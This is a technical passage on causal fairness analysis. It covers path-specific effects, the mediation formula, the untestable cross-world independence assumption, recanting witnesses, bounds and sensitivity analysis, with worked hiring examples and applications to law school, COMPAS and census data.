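Analysts can often compute an average path-specific effect even when the data are not enough to determine whether counterfactual fairness holds, because the average may not depend on how one person's potential outcomes are related to each other. But the calculation assumes cross-world independence, which no experiment on the recorded variables can test, and for some sets of paths even that assumption is not enough to compute the effect.

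Suppose recruiters have already made hiring decisions for a large pool of applicants. A is sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), M is 1 for an unbroken career and 0 for an interrupted one, and Y is 1 if the recruiters hired the applicant. As in the approval example, M is 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, but here the decision depends on more than M.

| | Share with unbroken careers | Hiring rate, interrupted career | Hiring rate, unbroken career |
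|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Women | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

### The mediation formula

The recruiters hired 54% of the men (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) and 36% of the women. If sex shares no hidden causes with careers or hiring, these rates equal E[Y(0)] and E[Y(1)], and the total effect is −0.18. The natural direct effect also requires E[Y(1, M(0))], the hiring rate if recruiters treated everyone as a woman but everyone had the career they would have had as a man. No applicant was ever in that situation, so the analyst has to derive the rate from the table:

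E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] P(M(0) = m)

= Σ_m E[Y(1, m)] P(M(0) = m), by cross-world independence

If consistency holds and there are no hidden common causes, we can compute from data the average outcome Y when A is set to 1 but the mediator M takes the value it would have had under A = 0: E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0).

The top line only groups people by the career they would have had as men. The middle line drops the condition M(0) = m, which assumes that a person's career as a man carries no information about how recruiters would treat that person as a woman with career m. The last line replaces potential outcomes with observed rates, which also requires that the data include women with each kind of career.

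The last line is the mediation formula. Here it gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. The direct effect is therefore 0.44 − 0.54 = −0.10, and the indirect effect is 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08. The share of people whose career would be unbroken as either sex (q in the approval example) is still unknown, but the formula doesn't use it.

An older method gets the same answer by multiplying coefficients from two regressions. In the table, being a woman lowers the chance of an unbroken career by 0.2, and an unbroken career raises the chance of being hired by 0.4, so the product is −0.08. Shpitser (2012) shows in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* that such products are a special case of the counterfactual definition, valid when the effects are linear and don't interact. He adds that even then the result depends on a form of cross-world independence.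 Many researchers make this assumption without stating it. Shpitser cites a count in which about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one mediation test.

The cross-world step needs no extra assumption when a computer program calculates its output from A and M alone, because Ŷ(1, m) is then the same number for everyone and is therefore independent of M(0). Recruiters respond to things that the file does not record, so Y(1, m) for their decisions varies from person to person and could be related to M(0).

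### Two mediators

The edge g-formula generalizes the mediation formula to several mediators. As in an ordinary graphical model, it multiplies the distributions of each variable given its direct causes, but it sets A to 1 on the arrows from A that begin a chosen path and to 0 on the other arrows from A.

Take the warehouse graph with the extra arrow B → F, under which long breaks make people less fit, and suppose again that the firm disallows every path except A → F → Ŷ. The formula gives

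E[Ŷ(1, F(0, B(1)), B(1))] = Σ_{f,b} E[Ŷ | A = 1, F = f, B = b] P(F = f | A = 0, B = b) P(B = b | A = 1).

For example, let F = 3.5 − A + 0.5B + U_F and leave the equation for B unchanged. Under the rule F + B − 2A, men average 8 points and women 2, so the total effect is −6. In the mixed case, people have women's careers, which average one year, but take the test as men with those careers would, averaging 4. The rule still subtracts two points for being a woman, so their average is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. The disallowed effect is therefore 3 − 8 = −5, and the remaining −1 is the effect of sex on the test itself.

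*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) lists the conditions for the formula. Consistency and the cross-world restrictions of the NPSEM-IE must hold, and the data must include every relevant combination of values. The chosen paths must also be edge consistent, meaning that no arrow out of A has to carry both values of A at once.

### The recanting witness

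Edge consistency fails when an allowed path and a disallowed path begin with the same arrow. Suppose a hiring program requires both an unbroken career (M = 1) and a recent training certificate (W = 1). Sex (A) directly affects only careers, which in turn affect who has a certificate. Employment offices send people with interrupted careers on courses, so 90% of them have a certificate, compared with 60% of everyone else. The firm allows careers to affect the hiring decision through training (A → M → W → Ŷ) but not directly (A → M → Ŷ).

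To measure the disallowed effect, the program must receive the career each person would have had as a woman and the certificate that would have followed from their career as a man. The nested counterfactual is Ŷ(M(1), W(M(0))), in which M takes two values. In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl named such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it reflects one value of A on one path and a different value on the other.

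The program hires a person in this mixed situation if M(1) = 1 and the certificate is there. A share q of people have M(0) = M(1) = 1, and 60% of them have the certificate. Another 0.4 − q have M(1) = 1 but M(0) = 0, and 90% of those have it. The hiring rate is therefore

0.6q + 0.9(0.4 − q) = 0.36 − 0.3q.

With everyone's sex set to man, the rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the disallowed effect is −0.3q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 0.4, this effect can range from 0 to −0.12. The total effect is −0.12 in every case, so the same records are compatible with all of the total effect being discriminatory or none of it. Assuming independent errors does not determine q, just as it did not for counterfactual fairness.

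The firm could avoid the problem by labeling both paths the same way. If it disallowed both, the effect would be −0.12, and if it allowed both, there would be no disallowed effect to measure. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) likewise finds that, in a graph with four paths from exposure to outcome, the effects along the two paths through the recanting witness cannot be identified separately, while the effects along the other two can.

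A rule without interactions also avoids it. If the program gave one point for an unbroken career and one for a certificate, the disallowed effect would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points whatever q is, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each part. This is why all the linear warehouse rules have definite disallowed effects.

### Hidden common causes

The mediation formula also fails if something unrecorded affects both the mediator and the decision. Suppose half of the applicants have connections in the industry. Connections help people stay in work, so 90% of connected men and 70% of connected women have unbroken careers, compared with 30% of unconnected men and 10% of unconnected women. Recruiters hire 80% of connected applicants and 20% of the rest. They ignore sex and career history, so sex has no effect on hiring along any path.

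An auditor without data on connections will get a different result. The formula gives 0.575 for E[Y(1, M(0))], and the hiring rate is 0.5 for both sexes, so the auditor reports a direct effect of +0.075 in favor of women and an indirect effect of −0.075 against them. This error occurs because an unbroken career is harder for women to achieve in this example. Among people who have one, 87.5% of the women are connected but only 75% of the men, so an auditor who compares men and women with the same career is comparing groups with different rates of connection. Shpitser calls this "explaining away" and illustrates it with a hallway light that has a switch at each end. Someone who sees the light come on and knows they did not touch their own switch can infer that another person used the other one.

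A general test for identification with hidden causes groups the recorded variables into districts, sets linked by hidden common causes. In this example, M and Y form a district. The direct effect requires A = 1 on the arrow into Y and A = 0 on the arrow into M, so the district receives conflicting values of A. Shpitser called this a recanting district. It prevents identification, as does a recanting witness, which is a recanting district with one member.

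Some path-specific effects can be identified even when there are hidden causes. In one of Shpitser's examples, an HIV therapy causes side effects, side effects make patients miss doses, and a patient's unrecorded general health influences both the side effects and survival. The effect of the therapy through missed doses alone is identified because side effects and survival, which form a district, both receive the baseline value of the therapy. Only the number of missed doses receives the active value, and it shares no hidden causes with them.

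Suppose two mediators, M₁ and M₂, occur in sequence, and M₁ is the recanting witness. An analyst who records M₁ can compute the effect along A → M₂ → Y under further independence assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) starts from that result and considers the case where M₁ is missing from the data.

### Effects for people with a given record

An average effect for the whole population may be identified when the effect for a particular group is not. In the recruiting example, men with unbroken careers have a hiring rate of 0.7. With cross-world independence, the direct effect for them is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.10. The effect through their careers depends on what share of them would have had an interrupted career as women, which would lower their hiring probability by 0.4. That share is 1 − q/0.6, so the effect is between −0.13 and −0.40, although the population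 average is exactly −0.08. Conditioning on the mediator makes the effect depend on the unknown q again. A path-specific criterion for individuals therefore has the same difficulty as counterfactual fairness whenever a disallowed path runs through a mediator in the record.

When some causes are hidden, even conditioning on a baseline variable can make a path-specific effect impossible to compute from the data. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, give a graph in which the data determine the average of Y(a, M(a')) but not its average among people with a given value of a baseline variable C. Their algorithm finds a formula for a conditional path-specific effect whenever one exists. It first turns as many of the conditions as possible into interventions, then identifies the joint distribution of the outcome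 and the remaining conditions, and divides it by the distribution of those remaining conditions. They mention limiting unfair effects within particular subpopulations as one use.

### Can any experiment test cross-world independence?

James Robins and Thomas Richardson objected in 2010 that no experiment can test the assumption behind the mediation formula. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) set out the argument in detail in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. Suppose researchers could assign both A and M at random, which gives four groups. If the average outcome in some group differed from the average among people with the same A and M whose M was not assigned, M and Y must have a hidden common cause. This experiment tests whether Y(1, m) is independent of M(1), and whether Y(0, m) is independent of M(0). It cannot test whether Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), because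 the two are never observed in the same person. Observing both would require testing the same person twice, as in Pearl's aspirin example.

Single-world models therefore assume only the independences that such an experiment could check. Robins proposed the standard one in 1986. According to Shpitser and colleagues, the NPSEM-IE imposes 32,423 more restrictions than this model for four binary variables. Under the single-world model, the recruiting data are compatible with any direct effect from −0.34 to +0.26, so the figure of −0.10 depends on the cross-world assumption as well as the data.

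*Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes the field as roughly divided between skeptics and advocates of the NPSEM. The defense, as Robins and colleagues report it, is that it is hard to imagine a realistic process that satisfies all the single-world independences but violates the cross-world ones. If M and Y shared a hidden cause, one would expect it to violate an independence within at least one world.

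They answer with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a trial (A = 1), researchers assign the drug (M) at random, and a clinic treats anyone whose eyes react badly to it. Outside the trial (A = 0), people choose whether to buy the drug, and there is no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. This willingness affects eyesight (Y) only through who takes the drug outside the trial, and only through who accepts the clinic's treatment inside it. Neither setting has any confounding. But willingness influences both M(0) and Y(1, m), so they are not independent, and the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

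*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* includes a similar example about knee replacement, walking speed and quality of life. In it, a gene slows walking in people who keep their own knee. Surgery removes this effect, but the same gene causes worse scarring after surgery.

Hiring could follow the same pattern. Suppose half of all applicants are assertive. Among men, assertiveness helps careers: every assertive man has an unbroken career, but only one in five of the others does. Recruiters do not hold it against them. Among women, it makes no difference to careers, but recruiters penalize it. They hire 30% of assertive women with unbroken careers and none with interrupted ones, compared with 90% and 40% of other women. All the figures in the original table stay the same. The true value of E[Y(1, M(0))], however, is

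0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.40,

not 0.44. The direct effect is −0.14 instead of −0.10, and the indirect effect is −0.04, half of what the formula gives.

An advocate of the NPSEM-IE can reply that assertiveness affects both careers and hiring, so it belongs in the graph as a common cause. Robins and colleagues accept that a graph with a hidden common cause of M and Y would correctly show that the direct effect can't be computed from the data. But an analyst who left out the common cause would find no sign of the mistake, even after assigning both sex and careers at random. Robins and colleagues also concede that if the model passed such an experiment, cross-world independence would almost certainly be more credible. Accepting that assumption would still require judgment about how careers and recruiters work.

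*Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) treats many mediators as one block and still assumes cross-world independence for the whole block, while acknowledging that this assumption is untestable. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that randomization cannot enforce it.

### Splitting the attribute into components

Separable effects replace the nested counterfactual with an intervention that someone might carry out. The standard example is smoking. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. Write N for exposure to nicotine and O for exposure to the rest. In existing data, N and O are always equal, because people either smoke or don't. A nicotine-free cigarette would set N = 0 and O = 1. Its users would have the blood pressure of nonsmokers, and at any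 given blood pressure they would have the heart attack rate of smokers. If blood pressure and heart attacks share no hidden causes, the average outcome is then

E[Y(N = 0, O = 1)] = Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, M = m] P(M = m | A = 0).

This is the mediation formula again, but without any cross-world assumption. A trial can test the prediction once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale.

For hiring, the components might be the sex that recruiters see on an application (O) and the sex that shaped the applicant's career (N). Whether sex or race is a bundle of such components is a separate dispute, but an experimenter can at least change O, by sending recruiters a random sample of real men's applications marked as women's. In the assertiveness example, if the applications show who is assertive, recruiters would hire 40% of these applicants. The formula predicts 44%, so the experiment would reveal the error.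 Invented applications with randomly assigned careers would not reveal it, because they would break the link between men's assertiveness and their careers.

This method cannot separate paths that begin with the same arrow. In the certificate example, sex affects only careers, so there is only one arrow to assign a component to. Robins and colleagues discuss a related case in which smoking affects an intermediate condition that affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. The formula for the effect of a nicotine-free cigarette depends on whether only nicotine or only the other toxins cause the condition. If both do, the effect cannot be determined from the existing data. A future trial that varied the components separately could help decide between these three theories.

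A separable effect may also not measure mediation at all. In *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, Chen and Lin (2025) require an indirect effect to be zero if, for every individual, either A does not affect M or M does not affect Y. They prove that the separable indirect effect can violate this requirement under the version of the model that experiments can test. That version only requires N to have no effect on Y outside M at the population level, so it allows individual effects that cancel out. The separable indirect effect meets the requirement if N never influences anyone's outcome except through M and O never influences anyone's M. But these conditions are untestable, and Chen and Lin show that the resulting model makes stronger assumptions than the NPSEM-IE, which separable effects were meant to replace.

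### Random draws from the mediator

Randomized interventional effects don't split A into components, but change how the mediator is set. Each person receives a career drawn at random from those that people would have as men, written G(0), instead of the career that person would have had as a man. The indirect effect becomes E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]. Because the draw is random, it is independent of Y(1, m). In the recruiting example, the result is again −0.08, but it no longer requires assuming cross-world independence. These effects also remain identified when A affects a recorded variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, whereas natural effects generally are not identified in that case.

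Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that the interventional indirect effect can be far from zero even when nobody is affected through the mediator. In a simplified version of his counterexample, half of the applicants would have unbroken careers as either sex, and recruiters hire them only if their careers are unbroken. The other half would have unbroken careers as men and interrupted ones as women, but they apply for jobs where careers don't matter. Changing an applicant's sex therefore never changes the hiring decision through their career. But if everyone is given a random career from the women's distribution, in which half are interrupted, half of the first group are not hired. With careers from the men's distribution, all of that group are hired, so the interventional indirect effect is −1/4.

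If a recorded trait that sex does not affect distinguished the two groups, the analyst could bring the effect back to zero by drawing careers within each group. In Miles's counterexample, the exposure affects the variable that distinguishes the groups, so this correction is not available. He proves that the effect can then come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that such a case would be extremely unusual, since it requires that no one whose mediator responds to the exposure also has an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out is a further assumption. Even under that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when everyone affected through the mediator is affected in the same direction. This is a serious defect when the effect is used to support a claim of discrimination, because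 a firm could appear to harm women through their careers without having turned down any woman for that reason. The effect is still useful for policy, since it measures what would happen if women had the same range of careers as men. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anyone would carry out the intervention, since doctors, for example, rarely assign treatments by random draw.

### How the alternatives relate

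In the simple graph with one mediator, the natural, separable and interventional indirect effects have the same formula. An analyst who calculates −0.08 can therefore choose the interpretation afterward, based on which assumptions seem credible. Chen and Lin recommend the interventional interpretation as the cautious default. They also find that only the natural effect always meets their requirement, and that the other two meet it only when they equal the natural effect.

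Miles had suggested recovering the natural effect another way, by assuming that A and M don't interact on average among people with the same M(0). Chen and Lin give a counterexample to his result for graphs with a confounder that A affects, and prove a replacement. Under the assumption, the direct effect is the same whatever value M is fixed at, so subtracting it from the total effect leaves the indirect effect. The recruiting table seems to support the assumption, since women's probability of being hired is 0.10 lower with either kind of career. But the table shows only averages over everyone, and the assumption concerns groups defined by the career each person would have had as a man. The assumption fails in the assertiveness example, which has the same table.

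Nabi and Benkeser (2026) ask what would have to be true for a natural effect to be a single-world quantity. They answer that there would have to be a susceptibility marker, a baseline trait that A does not affect and that determines M(0). In the recruiting example, people without the marker would have interrupted careers as either sex, and people with it would have unbroken careers as men. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for a woman whose career matches her marker (unbroken if she has it, interrupted if she doesn't). Its average is a mixture of ordinary single-world averages, one for each value of the marker. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are plausible in most settings.

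The marker also implies that nobody would have an unbroken career as a woman but an interrupted one as a man. This is the monotonicity assumption from the approval example, so q is 0.4 and the disallowed effect in the certificate example is −0.12. If the firm could record the marker, a single applicant with an unbroken career and no marker would disprove the assumption about the marker.

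## What can be done when the data cannot settle the answer?

When the data are compatible with many answers, the most cautious response is to report all of them. In the approval example, an approved applicant's chance of also being approved under A = 1 is between 0 and 2/3. That range can be read off a small table, but larger problems need a general method.

### Response types

Wu and colleagues use a technique that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. A background variable may have infinitely many values, but each value matters only for how it makes a recorded variable respond to its direct causes. If M has two values and A is its only cause, there are four possible responses: M is always 1, always 0, the same as A, or the opposite of A. Everyone belongs to one of these response types, and the inner cells of the approval table give the share of people in each type.

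Write t₁₁ for the share of people with M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 1, t₁₀ for those with M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 0, and so on. The records then require

t₁₁ + t₁₀ = 0.6, t₁₁ + t₀₁ = 0.4, and t₁₁ + t₁₀ + t₀₁ + t₀₀ = 1,

with no share below zero. The approved applicant's chance is t₁₁/0.6. Finding the smallest and largest values of such an expression under such constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Here the answers are 0 and 2/3.

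The method works for both criteria. In the certificate example, the disallowed effect is −0.3t₁₁, so it lies between −0.12 and 0. Wu and colleagues assume only that the causal graph is correct. If the analyst allows any relationship between the response types of different variables, the range also accounts for hidden common causes.

An auditor who tolerates effects of up to τ in either direction can call a rule fair if the whole range of possible effects lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if the whole range lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise the data are not enough to tell. In the certificate program example, they are not enough at a tolerance of 0.1, but at 0.15 the auditor can call the program fair.

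The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued variable has 4 types if it has one two-valued cause, 16 if it has two, and 65,536 if it has four. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables that prevent identification, such as a recanting witness, need types, which could make the program much smaller. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* instead limits the number of values a hidden variable can have. It shows that a model with this limit can still reproduce both the observed data and the counterfactual quantity of interest.

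A cruder bound can be computed without a linear program. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021), which concerns systems that learn which option to offer each person, replaces the unknown mediators with whichever values make the expected result lowest or highest. In the approval example, this gives bounds of 0 and 1, which do not narrow the range of possible answers.

Wu and colleagues compared their linear program with a method for counterfactual fairness that three of them had published earlier in 2019. They used simulated data without hidden common causes, so they could calculate the true effects for four kinds of record.

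| Record | True effect | Earlier method | Linear program | Verdict of the program (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 | Undecided |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 | Unfair |
| 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 | Undecided |

The earlier method settled none of the four cases. Its intervals are all 0.417 wide, the width the cruder bound would give. The improvement was larger for a path-specific effect whose true value is 0.179. An older method bounded it between −0.261 and 0.266, and the linear program bounded it between 0.177 and 0.184. On the Adult census data, the program found that four of eight groups defined by age, education and marital status were treated unfairly and one was treated fairly. It could not decide the other three.

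These results depend on there being no hidden common causes. When Wu and colleagues added one to the simulation, every interval for an individual path-specific effect was exactly 1 wide. For one kind of record, the true effect was 0.151 and the interval ran from −0.455 to 0.545. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an interval that wide leaves every probability of the counterfactual decision possible.

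### Bounds without cross-world independence

For the recruiting table, the mediation formula gave a direct effect of −0.10, but without assuming cross-world independence, the effect could be anything from −0.34 to +0.26. This range follows from the limits on how often two events can occur together. If the events have probabilities p and r, the probability that both occur is at most the smaller of p and r, and at least p + r − 1, or zero if that is negative.

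A person would be hired as a woman with the career they would have had as a man in either of two cases. In the first, they would have an interrupted career as a man (probability 0.4) and would be hired as a woman with an interrupted career (probability 0.2). Both are true of between 0 and 20% of people. In the second, they would have an unbroken career as a man (probability 0.6) and would be hired as a woman with an unbroken career (probability 0.6). Both are true of between 20% and 60% of people. Adding the two cases puts E[Y(1, M(0))] between 0.2 and 0.8, and subtracting the men's hiring rate of 0.54 gives a range of −0.34 to 0.26.

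*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bounds Robins and Richardson derived for this case have the same form. These bounds are valid but may be wider than necessary, because adding the narrowest bounds for each part does not always give the narrowest bounds for the sum.

If careers and hiring may also share hidden causes, the range for the recruiting data becomes −0.54 to +0.46. Its width is again 1, so the records would be compatible with recruiters hiring everyone or no one in the mixed situation. Using separable effects does not narrow this range, because Breum and colleagues find that the bounds on separable and natural effects are identical when there are hidden common causes. They recommend choosing between the two based on interest and clarity.

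Breum and colleagues use the example of a trial that assigned infants to eat or avoid peanuts. In the subset they analyzed, 13.7% of the infants who avoided peanuts developed an allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. They estimated that avoidance raised the risk by 6.6 percentage points through channels other than a measured immune response. When they dropped the assumption of cross-world independence, the effect could be anywhere from just below zero to about 25 points. When they also allowed for hidden common causes, the range was −32 to +41 points. They suggest that analysts report all three results, which would show readers how much a finding depends on each assumption.

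### The share of people harmed along a path

An average path-specific effect can also hide harm to individuals. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) bound the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off along the direct or the indirect path. They still assume cross-world independence, which identifies the averages of the nested counterfactuals, but without assuming how one person's counterfactual outcomes are related.

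In the recruiting example, 54% of people would be hired as men and 44% would be hired as women with the same careers. At least 10% must therefore lose a job along the direct path, and at most 54% can, because only people who would be hired as men can lose a job. Yan and colleagues' method gives these limits when it uses only the two averages. The table gives a lower maximum because both outcomes involve the same career. At most 30% of people who would have interrupted careers as men can lose a job this way, and at most 40% of those who would have unbroken careers can, so the maximum is 36% overall.

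Yan and colleagues contrast harm with fairness, which they describe in terms of disparities between groups. This contrast is overstated for counterfactual fairness, whose unit-level version requires that changing the protected attribute harm nobody. For a path-specific criterion, separate bounds for each path are useful because gains along one path can offset losses along another. In one example from Yan and colleagues, the treatment harms nobody overall, although each path on its own harms half the population.

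Yan and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that offered American families vouchers to move to neighborhoods with less poverty. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. They estimate that the offer worsened the mental health of between 32% and 46% of adults through channels other than neighborhood poverty, or at least 27% after allowing for sampling error. These figures include adults whose mental health worsened only slightly. The estimate for harm through neighborhood poverty ranges from 4% to 94% of adults.

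### Varying the hidden confounding

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. The approach goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies it to models with additive, normally distributed errors.

1. Fit the equations as if the errors were independent, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on the residuals.
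2. Fit the same equations again, now assuming that the errors have a correlation of p.
3. Use the second model to compute each person's record under a different value of A.
4. Give that record to the predictor from the first step and see how much the prediction changes. The average squared change is the measure of unfairness.

With two mediators, the analyst repeats this for a range of values of p. With more than two, an optimization procedure searches for the worst combination of correlations up to a chosen limit. Experts then have to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible.

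On the law school data, the fair predictor's unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Data from a survey of British health service staff showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's, not as the change in their predictions when race changes, so the comparison does not show that the fair predictor was fairer under confounding.

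Correlated errors may also threaten counterfactual fairness less than the experiments suggest. Take the warehouse equation in which long breaks make people less fit, F = 3.5 − A + 0.5B + U_F, and suppose both errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who assumes independent errors will regress F on A and B and get F = 2 + B, which has no direct effect of sex on the test. This equation is wrong, but it gives the right answer when sex changes along every path. As a man, Maria would have had two more years of unbroken work, and both equations give her two more points on the test.

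The same holds for any model of this kind if sex is independent of the errors and the fitted equations are flexible enough. The residuals then depend only on the true errors, so a predictor built from them remains counterfactually fair. Some of the unfairness in the experiments may therefore come from poorly fitted equations, and Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that these caused the initial jump.

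The wrong equation matters for a path-specific criterion because, under the rule F + B − 2A, the analyst would calculate a disallowed effect of −6 instead of −5 and attribute to the career gap a point that women lose on the test itself. Assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 imply that sex itself changes the test result by 0, −1 and −2.3 points respectively, and all three fit the records equally well. Kilbertus and colleagues outline a path-specific version of their procedure, in which the predictor uses residuals for the disallowed mediators and recorded values for the allowed ones.

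The method keeps the errors additive, so it never varies how one person's potential outcomes relate to each other. It also varies only the correlations among the mediators' errors, and leaves out hidden causes that the mediators share with the protected attribute. Fawkes and colleagues excluded race from their formal analysis because of such causes.

### Using several models at once

Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that a designer write down several plausible causal models and train a predictor to be approximately fair in all of them. A prediction may change by at most ε when A changes:

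|Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(a')| ≤ ε in every model.

If a model gives a distribution of counterfactuals, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. During training, a penalty discourages violations.

In the warehouse example, this requirement limits how much a rule can use the test. As a man, Maria would have scored 7 on the test in the original model but 3 under the altered fitness equation. A linear rule that is exactly fair to everyone in both models has to ignore the test, as B + 2A does. If ε is one point, the test can have a weight of at most one half for Maria's record. For example, with her actual test score of 6 and two years of unbroken work, 0.5F + B + 1.5A gives her 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. As a man she would get 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 in the original model and 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 in the altered one. The guarantee also covers only the models on the list.

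*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* generates the list of graphs by computer and uses it to audit existing classifiers. An algorithm searches for causal graphs that fit the data and satisfy constraints the analyst sets, such as requiring that no other variable in the data causes race. Repeating the search on resampled data produces a collection of graphs. The auditor fits linear equations to each graph and counts how many decisions would change if the protected attribute changed.

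In a simulation, a classifier's negative decisions switched to positive for 21% of people on average when the analyst set no constraints on the causal graph, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 68%. Requiring the protected attribute to come first in the causal order raised the average to 60% and narrowed the interval to 50–71%. When the analyst forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the two features, the average fell to 0.3%, with an interval of 0–5%. The last two results contradict each other, though their narrower intervals make both look fairly certain. A narrow interval means that the permitted graphs agree, and they can agree even if the analyst has excluded the correct graph.

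The paper also audited three classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS court records without using race. With race, age and sex placed first in the causal order, between 26% and 42% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black, across the three classifiers. The intervals were at most five points wide. On the Adult data, the audit found no clear discrimination without constraints, but it found unfairness to women with confidence once the analyst fixed the causal order. All the graphs in these audits assume that there are no hidden variables.

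A designer can also avoid the uncertain parts of the graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a 2022 method by Zuo and colleagues that uses a partly known graph to select variables that the protected attribute does not affect. This method supports Level 1 counterfactual fairness and shares its drawback that few such variables may exist.

### Changing what is measured or constrained

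Nabi and Shpitser recommend first trying to record the hidden common cause, or a reliable substitute for it. In the example where industry connections affected both careers and hiring, an auditor who knew which applicants had connections would have found no direct effect of sex. For counterfactual fairness, more measurements usually only narrow the range of possible answers.

If nobody can record the hidden cause, their next suggestion is to constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identified. When careers and hiring share a hidden cause, the direct effect of sex is not identified, but the total effect is if sex itself has no hidden causes in common with them. Write d for the direct effect and r for the effect through careers. If both are negative, or both positive, then

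|d| ≤ |d + r|,

so keeping the total effect within some limit also keeps the direct effect within it. If the signs differ, this protection disappears. Recruiters could lower women's chances by 10 percentage points directly while women's careers raised them by 10 points, and the total effect would be zero.

Nabi and Shpitser state this condition, but their training method makes it harder to meet because it can turn a direct penalty into a bonus that offsets the career gap. The signs then differ in the corrected model even if they agreed in the original data. Knowing the signs in past decisions is therefore enough to audit those decisions, but not to train a new rule. Constraining more paths also removes effects that the firm meant to allow.

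Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu proposed a different solution in 2017. As Nabi and Shpitser describe it, when a path-specific effect was not identified, the method cut some of the paths from the protected attribute to the outcome until the effect became identified. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success". If the original graph represents what the analyst believes about discrimination, then removing discrimination from a different graph gives no assurance about the real world. They would rather make no correction until a better method exists than make one that leaves discriminatory practice in place.

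The certificate example supports them. Deleting the arrow from careers to certificates would remove the recanting witness. If half the applicants are women, 75% of all applicants have a certificate, and the altered model gives a disallowed effect of (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.75 = −0.15. Under the original graph, the effect must lie between −0.12 and 0, so the original graph and data together rule out the altered model's answer. Zhang, Wu and Wu themselves turned to bounds for unidentified path-specific effects in 2018. Using such bounds to train a fair predictor is harder, because the designer must minimize the largest effect that the data allow. Wu and colleagues left that problem for future work.

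## What have the two criteria shown on real decisions, and at what cost?

In most applied work on the two criteria, researchers assume a causal graph, fit it to the data and report a single estimate for each effect rather than bounds. The accuracy of their results therefore depends on the accuracy of the graph, more so in some studies than in others.

### The founding experiments

Kusner and colleagues first tested counterfactual fairness on the records of 21,790 US law students. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, undergraduate grades and law school entrance exam scores, and compared two fair predictors with two ordinary regressions. The first fair predictor (Level 2) used only a hidden "knowledge" variable inferred from the students' records. The second (Level 3) used the parts of the undergraduate grades and exam scores that race and sex did not explain.

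| Predictor of first-year grades | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Counterfactually fair, Level 2 | 0.929 |
| Counterfactually fair, Level 3 | 0.918 |

The fair predictors had 5% to 6% more error than the full regression, and the one with the stronger assumptions had less error than the other. To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues used the fitted Level 2 model to simulate students and counterparts of the same students with a different race or sex. The ordinary regressions predicted different grades when race changed, even when race was not an input, but changing sex made little difference. This check assumes the causal model is correct. If the model is wrong about how race affects exam scores, the simulated counterparts are wrong too, and the "fair" predictors may treat real students unfairly.

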